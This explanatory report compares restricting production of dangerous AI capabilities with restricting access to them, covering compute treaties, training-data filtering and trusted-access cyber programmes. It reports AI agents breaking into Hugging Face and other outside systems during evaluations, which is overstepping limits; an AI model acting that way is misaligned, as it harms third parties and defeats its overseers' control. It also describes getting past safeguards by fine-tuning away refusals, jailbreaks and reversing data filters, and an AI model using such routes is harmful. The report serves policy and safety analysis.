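# Restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities compared with restricting their production

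## What production and access controls are, and how to compare them

An AI system has a dangerous capability when it can materially help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. There are two ways to keep such a capability from people who would misuse it. A production control prevents or delays the creation of the capability. For example, a government might cap the size of training runs, or a developer might leave certain virology papers out of the training data. An access control allows the capability to exist but limits who can use it, where, or how. Opinion divides roughly three ways. Some people want nobody to build the most dangerous systems. Others think that guarding a system well protects almost as well as not building it, and keeps the benefits. A third group expects both kinds of control to weaken over time and would focus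 on defences, such as faster software patching.

Public debate tends to reduce production and access controls to a choice between "open" and "closed" AI. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that this choice obscures two separate decisions, namely how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability on what terms. They would use both kinds of control, with a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system and tiers of access below it. The open question is how far the tiers could substitute for the ceiling.

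### From chips to harm

To train a model, a developer uses specialised chips and a large body of data to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, defines weights as the values that specify how a model transforms an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Training is expensive, but copying the file of weights it produces costs little.

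The developer then decides how to release the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a hosted model later but cannot close an open-weight one. Brammer counts seven levels from fully closed to fully open.

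The host of a model can filter requests, cap how many a user sends, keep logs and cut a user off. Toh and Jain add that the host can update the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could do some monitoring, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out, but nobody monitors a model on a private machine.

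Two techniques let people get a capability without paying for the original training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which can add skills or remove refusals. It can cost far less than the original training. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 family at about $6 million in early 2024 cloud prices, while Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of one large Llama 2 model for under $200. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a rival can attempt it as an ordinary customer of a hosted model.

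The table follows a capability along this path and marks where each control acts.

| Stage | What a control can do there | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit sales, or the number of chips in one training run | Production |
| Data | Leave hazardous material out | Production |
| Training | Forbid, cap or delay a run | Production |
| Weights | Withhold the file and guard it against theft | Access |
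| Hosting | Choose regions and premises; filter, log, cut off | Access |
| User | Check identity and purpose | Access |
| Harm | Patch software, screen DNA orders | Neither: a defence |

The line between production and access controls is less clear than in the table. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is a production control on one capability, even if the developer then releases the whole model. Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable protections for open-weight models, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information when using the model, for instance through a search tool.

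Fine-tuning also blurs the line between production and access controls. A user who adds a dangerous skill to downloaded weights is producing a capability long after the original developer has finished, and a cap on large training runs would not cover this. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning, rather than by what it can do on release day.

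### Where, how and by whom

The simplest access controls limit where a model runs. A provider can refuse connections from certain countries or keep a model on machines inside one secured building.

Limits on how people use a model cover the interface, the safeguards and the tools. The interface determines whether a user sees only the model's answers or also some of its workings. Safeguards are trained refusals, filters and monitoring. Tool limits matter more as models begin to take actions as well as answer questions. A model that can describe a software flaw is less dangerous if it can't run code against somebody's network.

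Limits by person depend on who the user is and whether they have been vetted. In Toh and Jain's scheme, anyone may use a small teaching model anonymously, researchers must register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations may use frontier models, with full logging and no downloadable weights. Several AI developers offer a version of this called trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

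A developer can also loosen the limits over time. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through the API, and finally it published the full weights. The staged release was an access control while the weights stayed private, but publishing them ended all limits on who could use the model, where and how.

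### Three kinds of misuser

A control that stops a bored teenager may do nothing about an intelligence service, so it helps to keep three kinds of misuser apart.

Opportunists have a motive but little skill or money, so they use whatever is easy to find. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that a good chat interface helps them as much as it helps everybody else. Large open-weight models are harder for them to use. The paper estimates that, in early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required chips costing at least $200,000, although a small distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would run on a personal computer.

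Skilled criminals can fine-tune a model, rent computing power and pose as legitimate customers. States and their contractors can do all of that, and can also try to steal model weights or pay for their own training run. A production control restricts them only if it applies in their territory or cuts off their supply of chips.

The evidence of concern covers both ends of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. It also says that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

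The three kinds are not separate in practice. Tse and colleagues, who use four levels instead of three, consider what passes between levels more important than any single level. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and post the result, which people with no skill can then download. So the question for an open-weight model is whether anyone who can remove its safeguards will share the result.

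Brammer borrows an idea from earlier work on the publication of research. The people who gain most from a technical paper are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Controls likewise matter most for people in this zone, because barring someone who could not have used the capability, or who could soon build it themselves, achieves nothing.

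### Marginal risk

The concept of marginal risk makes that idea measurable. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk they pose to society compared with a reference point, such as closed models or web search. In their six-step method, the analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, lists existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, estimates how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

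They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, since a fine-tuned open model lets a non-expert target a specific person, but little for automated discovery of software flaws. The second finding dates from February 2024 and should not carry much weight now. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

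The benefit of a control is the harm that misusers would do without it, minus the harm they still do with it by turning to the next best tool. That tool is often a rival developer's open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest model already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. If the baseline is the riskiest available model, each new release can look harmless while total risk rises. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds that a rival's model without safeguards makes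 one's own safeguards pointless only if misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. Safeguards therefore keep some value after a rival has caught up, though how much is unknown.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer builds a model with a new dangerous capability. Unrestricted release would give the capability to 100 misusers a year, spread evenly over the months. After six months a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, and for simplicity every misuser can switch to it at once. Nothing the original developer does after that affects misuse, so only the first six months count.

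In those six months, release leads to 50 cases, where a case is one misuser who obtains the capability. A production control leads to none. Some misusers get past an access control, by a jailbreak or a false identity, and the share who do is its leakage. At 5% leakage, an access control leads to 2.5 cases, so it prevents 95% as many cases as the production control. Most people would consider that close enough to the production control, particularly if the model is also useful.

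If someone steals the weights after two months and spreads them freely, leakage accounts for 0.8 cases before the theft and the remaining four months add 33.3, for a total of about 34. The access control then prevents less than a third of the cases the production control would have prevented.

Three quantities drive these results: leakage, the chance that someone copies the capability out of the provider's hands, and the lag, which is the time until a model that anyone can use has the same capability. Write r for the number of misusers a month, s for leakage, L for the lag in months, and p for the chance of a theft at month t, before the lag is over. The expected number of cases under an access control is then

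r × [ sL + p(1 − s)(L − t) ]

The first term is leakage through the access controls, and the second is what theft adds. With the numbers above, a theft probability of only about 8% adds as many expected cases as six months of leakage. A provider with excellent identity checks and mediocre security should probably have spent more of its money on security.

Changing only the lag shows that it matters in a different way. The table gives the number of cases before the rival's model arrives.

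| | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 8.3 | 50 | 200 |
| Production control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access control, 5% leakage | 0.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Same, with weights stolen after 2 months | 0.4 | 34 | 184 |

Security is most valuable to the developer who is furthest ahead. When the lag is only one month, there is little to protect, and the choice between the two controls affects less than half a case. A two-year lag leaves much more to protect, and a theft in the second month would leave almost none of it protected.

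The example misleads in two respects. First, it counts cases, which suits fraud or petty hacking, where twice the cases do roughly twice the harm, but suits a pandemic badly, because one case may be enough. If 50 people try independently and each has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. Reducing that to 5% would require cutting leakage to about 0.1%. The chance of a catastrophe is lower than 92%, because someone who obtains the capability may still fail to cause one. Second, the people who get through will tend to be the skilled ones rather than a random sample.

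The example also assumes the same lag under either control, but a production control that binds rivals too would lengthen it. Suppose such a rule delays the rival's model from month six to month eighteen. The production control then yields no cases for eighteen months, while an access control at one company yields 2.5 in the first six months and, once the rival has published, 100 in the next twelve. Nearly all of that difference arises because the production control binds rivals and the access control does not. A law against publishing such weights, which is roughly what Toh and Jain want for frontier models, would also bind rivals and so remove much of the difference. A company that merely declines to build the model does not delay its rivals, except to the extent that the model would have helped them, by giving them answers to distil or by proving that such a model can be built.

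## The case for controlling production

In the worked example, a single theft did far more damage than six months of jailbreaks and false identities. The case for controlling production starts from this weakness in access restrictions. If a dangerous model is never trained, nobody can steal it, leak it or strip out its safeguards. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that stopping the use of powerful weights becomes very difficult once they reach malicious actors or the public, and that authorities could avoid this problem by preventing the training. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

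Supporters also think it is easier to monitor how models are produced than how they are used. A popular hosted model has millions of users, and an access control has to work on all of them for as long as the model exists. There are far fewer large training runs, and each needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Barnett and colleagues count only dozens of factories that make such advanced chips.

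Another reason to control production is that a government can lift a halt on training if it came too early, but a developer cannot recall published weights, even if the tests missed something dangerous. This difference favours waiting as long as nobody can say in advance how dangerous the next model will be. The argument is strongest against open-weight release. A company can still switch off a hosted model, so in that case the argument depends on how likely someone is to steal the weights first. Delay can also cause permanent losses, since some patients will die waiting for a drug that a better model would have helped to find sooner.

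Restricting customers' access also does nothing to prevent harm during a developer's own testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

In the most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty against AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their main fear is that such a system would escape human control, which screening customers would do little to prevent. They treat a reduction in misuse as an extra benefit. But if misuse is the only concern, that reduction alone has to justify all the drawbacks of a halt.

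### Limiting training runs

Limits on training are usually set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it to tests of what a model can do because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. An authority can also apply a computing limit before the dangerous model exists.

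Under the MIRI treaty, governments would next locate existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so 16 running at half their peak speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.

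A developer might try to evade this by spreading a run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such a run is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which makes it hard to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's supply. The paper also describes how to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would also be a warning.

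Owners then report their chips and the work they run on them, and developers apply for permission to train above the lower threshold. Inspectors check the reports. They have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) because the treaty would let people keep using existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals of this kind and separates checks that catch forbidden work as it runs from audits that uncover false declarations afterwards. Five of the eight would put tamper-proof cameras in data centres.

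Enforcement can prevent a violation or respond to one. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it with income tax, where employers withhold part of each wage and the tax office later collects any tax still owed. For chips, a licence or a built-in limit would block a run above the threshold, and fines or seizure would follow if an audit found that one had happened anyway. Against a state that refuses to comply, Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project.

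Some of this technology does not exist yet. Barnett and colleagues rate each measure as high if no technical obstacle remains, medium if real-world use would take significant effort, and low if there is no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Define a computing threshold | High |
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
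| Gather chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Track location with features built into the chip | Low |
| Restrict use with features built into the chip | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer hardware | Low |

A halt that began soon would therefore depend on people inspecting buildings, which is more intrusive than automatic checks inside the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are more hopeful about partial measures. They think checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what they are used for could be in place within about a year if private companies do much of the work for a short-staffed US export agency. However, rival states also have to trust the checks. If they don't, their last resort may be to switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). That would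 also end the use of existing models and make the halt much more expensive.

By the same ratings, access controls are about as ready as production controls. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of controlled access for a limited set of users as high and that of security for model weights as medium. Most of the halt plans they examine need both access and production controls, because existing models would remain after a halt.

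### Where to set the threshold

A fixed limit on computation allows more capable models each year because algorithms and data improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models needed.

Scher and colleagues would start with a low limit on training compute and also forbid some research into better algorithms. The research ban weakens the claim that production is easy to monitor, because researchers are far more numerous than giant data centres and much harder to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do the forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in an approved run on monitored chips. Inspectors would need to check approved runs for unfamiliar methods.

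A low threshold would also cover many more developers. At a rental price of $4 an hour and half of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s costs a little over $2 million, which many companies could afford. The limit would also come too late for some models, because anyone can already download their weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A higher threshold would leave fewer runs to watch but let more dangerous models through.

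Barnett and colleagues offer a cruder alternative that avoids some of these problems, which is to stop producing new AI chips worldwide. Advanced chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that the factories had shut down, without having to find out what any chip was computing. But existing chips would stay in use, and Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so the plan would lose value with every year of delay.

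### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can leave hazardous material out of training data without a treaty or inspectors. The main evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on all the data and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

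To build the filter, the team had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and keep those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

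The team tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions related to biological threats. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original set. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The team cautions that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests don't show. The models were also weaker than other open-weight models of their size.

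The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attacks for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which many companies do for ordinary reasons, did not restore the missing knowledge.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a biology abstract that contained the answer. An extra safeguard that scrambles the model's internal handling of dangerous topics prevented this, but fine-tuning combined with a supplied text defeated every defence the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can find it without the model. That is a good answer when the misuser needs a single fact, but a weaker one when they need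 help applying the text, as a novice probably would.

Follow-up work in 2026 tested other subjects and methods, but on smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model lost a little ability in biology, which is close to medicine, and none in more distant subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

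Results for specialised biology models are less favourable. Developers already withhold some data from these models. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested such exclusions in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins, and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The unfiltered models improved a great deal with size. The filtered models got only about 36% of that improvement on viral proteins, but 99% of it on other proteins.

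However, most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none in the influenza family. The team could also restore the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which cost at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model. They calculate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker has a suitable dataset.

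Whether an attacker can get the excluded data matters more than the price of computing. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can download what the developer left out. Text that teaches weapon-making is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that their research datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and those were harmless substitutes for such material. Data exclusion therefore protects best where the missing material is scarce and takes expertise to collect. Even then, one capable group could restore the skill in an open-weight model and share it with everyone else. If the developer hosts the model instead of releasing it, such a group can't get the weights, and a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never had.

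Some people object to the method itself. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government could use the same filters to suppress political information, and that filtering public datasets could affect other developers' models without their knowledge. If developers published a list of what they removed, by topic, this kind of abuse would be easier to notice.

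### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

Data exclusion works only if developers can separate the dangerous skill from useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as writing offensive text. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give coding as a harder case, because the ability that makes a model useful to programmers also helps attackers.

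*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. A blog post, *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), quotes Anthropic as calling the model's hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is right, there was no separate hacking training that Anthropic could have left out. A developer could still remove examples of attack code from the training data, but a model that programs and reasons well enough would probably work out much of what was missing.

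One reply is to limit general capability instead, by capping training runs. A cap covers skills that nobody can separate from the rest, and even skills that nobody predicted, but it holds back programming ability along with hacking ability. It also has to be in place before a dangerous system exists. After that, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, limits on training matter less and governance has to focus on how people run the system. This is already the case for hacking at the level of Mythos Preview.

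Another reply is to train the model so that the skill can be removed later. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that concentrate knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small part of the model, which the developer can then cut out. The developer then has two models, one without the skill for the public and one with it for trusted users. This would combine a production control on the public model with an access control on the full one, which would still need protection from theft. So far researchers have tried this on models of up to about 5 billion weights, and it is unclear whether it would work for a skill as diffuse as hacking.

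### Defensive uses and rivals

A halt also prevents people from using the capability for defence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. If a halt had stopped the model from being built, those organisations would have had to look for the flaws with older methods.

The flaws would have stayed in the software either way, open to any skilled human attacker.

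Supporters of a halt reply that it would leave today's models running, so defenders would keep the tools they already have. For biology, they can also cite a suggestion from O'Brien and colleagues that a provider could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted database only when a trusted user needs it. A model trained this way can still use dangerous text it is given, which is otherwise a weakness but here lets a vetted vaccine researcher get help that the public can't. Hacking has no equally simple solution, so a production control would probably set defenders back most there.

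Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has other drawbacks. It would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, ending the American lead in AI, risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or who worries only about misuse, has much less reason to agree.

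The treaty also depends on rivals' cooperation, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The larger gain comes only from a halt that binds rivals too. With a six-month lag, as in the worked example, a country that halts alone gains little over one that builds the model and guards it well, unless someone steals the weights or a single case would be catastrophic.

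## The case for controlling access

Whether restricting access to a model can protect as well as halting its production depends on how the developer restricts access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a general design in which the developer lets customers use the model without giving them the model file, which they could copy. The developer can then set different limits for different customers.

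The alternative is to publish part of the model and hold back the rest. Shevlane doubts that this can work, because no partial release would allow only harmless uses. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

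Structured access combines two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. Withholding the weights prevents much of this alteration and copying, and capping the number of requests makes distillation harder.

Shevlane gives the example of a developer that doesn't want people to use its model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could train on everything and turn away customers who want diagnoses. The second option keeps the medical knowledge available for other purposes. The same reasoning applies to hacking. Developers can't easily separate the dangerous skill from ordinary programming, but access controls only require them to distinguish between users.

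A provider can also correct its mistakes. A limit on training requires someone to predict what a model will be able to do, whereas a provider can watch what customers do with the model and then tighten or loosen the rules. OpenAI worked this way with GPT-3, an early language model. It sorted uses into generally safe ones, forbidden ones and ones it would judge case by case, and it could cut off customers who broke the rules. However, correction only helps if the first harms are small enough to learn from, as they are with spam but not with a pandemic.

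### When a restriction is worth its cost

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: someone obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. Production and access controls both act at the first stage. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act later where possible, such as by stopping fake images from spreading or prosecuting the people who made them, because early measures tend to hinder a larger number of legitimate users.

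Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability make most sense when the harm is severe, when later measures are not enough on their own, and when the restriction can target misusers. The first two conditions can justify halting production as easily as checking users' identities. The third favours access controls, because a cap on training affects everyone who would have used the model. The case for access controls therefore depends on how well the provider can tell users apart. Anderljung and Hazell do not rule out production controls, and would have developers refrain from building systems designed to cause harm, and possibly some dual-use systems if dangerous capabilities keep emerging unexpectedly.

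In computer security, a request alone often doesn't show whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may own the software and want to repair it, or may be planning to break into it. A filter based only on the request will either obstruct the owner or help the attacker. Providers have therefore started to check the person as well as the request.

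### Serving defenders first

A provider that can tell users apart can also give defenders a capability before attackers have it. Security researchers call this differential access, and it has two main designs.

A developer that promotes access tries to get as many defenders as possible to use its tools. It may offer free credits, early versions or help with installation, or even publish the weights. This approach suits capabilities that would add little to what attackers already have.

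A developer that manages access sorts users into tiers according to how well they protect themselves and how much others depend on them. An operating system maker might get a model that carries out whole simulated attacks. An independent researcher might get one that proves a flaw is real but won't plan a campaign against a particular target, and the public would get the ordinary model. A stricter version of this design limits the most dangerous capabilities to a handful of defenders.

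Schemes that control access usually admit software suppliers first. When a supplier repairs a flaw, it protects every customer who installs the update, while a hospital with the same model mostly protects itself. Suppliers also tend to have better security, so a thief is less likely to steal their login details. But schools, water companies and small hospitals have to wait, even though criminals already attack them. If a hostile state builds or steals an equally good model in the meantime, these organisations have to defend themselves without one. A developer can reduce this problem by controlling access to its strongest model and promoting the use of its next strongest.

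### How a restricted release works

The steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company revised on 6 October. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and choose one of three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
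|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants who want to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, need more evidence than other applicants. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Both must attest that they run background checks and use devices the organisation controls. Anthropic therefore relies on the applicant's word for some protections, but its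 software enforces others. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit.

Approval loosens the filters, but all tiers still forbid extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally stores customers' requests to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Security firms need separate approval to serve clients, and under the managed-service option the clients receive finished work but do not query the model themselves.

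Organisations that are exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption when they join the programme. Anthropic then has much less data to examine if someone at one of these organisations misuses the model or loses a password.

Anthropic tested the tiers with a benchmark of ten multistage hacking challenges, which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted five times each under each tier's safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. They stopped 46 with Defense Access, and the other four succeeded. They stopped none with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34. The model's success rate without any safeguards was 67.6%, practically the same as with Red Team Access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic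 Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

The filters clearly separate the public from approved users, at least on these ten challenges, though a person who disguises an attack might succeed more often than the benchmark results suggest. The filters made no difference for Red Team members in this test, so preventing leakage from that group depends on vetting and secure logins. Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access, and a misuser can try again after failing. If attempts were independent and each had an 8% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 57% chance of producing at least one success. But each blocked attempt would usually leave a record, and Anthropic could act on it before the tenth.

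### Restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors checked all users for suspicious activity, and security professionals could prove their identity to avoid unnecessary refusals. A smaller, invited group could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. It expected other companies to make similar models widely available soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to start early.

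Anthropic took a narrower approach on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. They included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which shows that a developer can promote a model to chosen defenders while denying it to everyone else. It said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

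A week later, OpenAI extended its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) followed on 7 May. Even verified users could not use these models to steal credentials, deploy malware or break into other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* (2026). From 1 June they also needed a phishing-resistant login.

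In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its initial group of roughly 50. The new members came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop, and included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* reports Anthropic's estimate that, for most of the new members, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic still held off on a general release, saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

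The July break-in at Hugging Face was one of several accidents that customer checks can't prevent. Anthropic disclosed afterwards that its models had compromised outside companies' systems several times during evaluations, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026).

Few production controls could be relaxed as gradually as Anthropic relaxed access to its Mythos models. By October it had merged Project Glasswing with its older scheme for security professionals to create the three tiers described above, and had moved existing Glasswing members into the highest. Individual researchers could now apply to use Claude Mythos 5.1 for defensive work. Six months earlier, only some 50 organisations had access to the first Mythos model.

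Both companies set November dates for rules on indirect access to their models. Anthropic's updated usage policy, in force from 12 November, bars use in regions the company does not support, and by organisations elsewhere whose headquarters, majority owners or controllers are in such a region. From 20 November, OpenAI was to review outside services that connect users directly to its models. These services must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Without such rules, a reseller could give access to someone the developer would have refused.

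### A few defenders or many

OpenAI objected in April to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria and automated identity checks, like the ones banks use on their customers, instead of case-by-case decisions. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it said that defenders should have broad access but that access should increase with trust and safeguards. But OpenAI still decided who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. The two companies therefore disagreed more about how many people to admit and how much of the vetting to automate than about whether to vet people.

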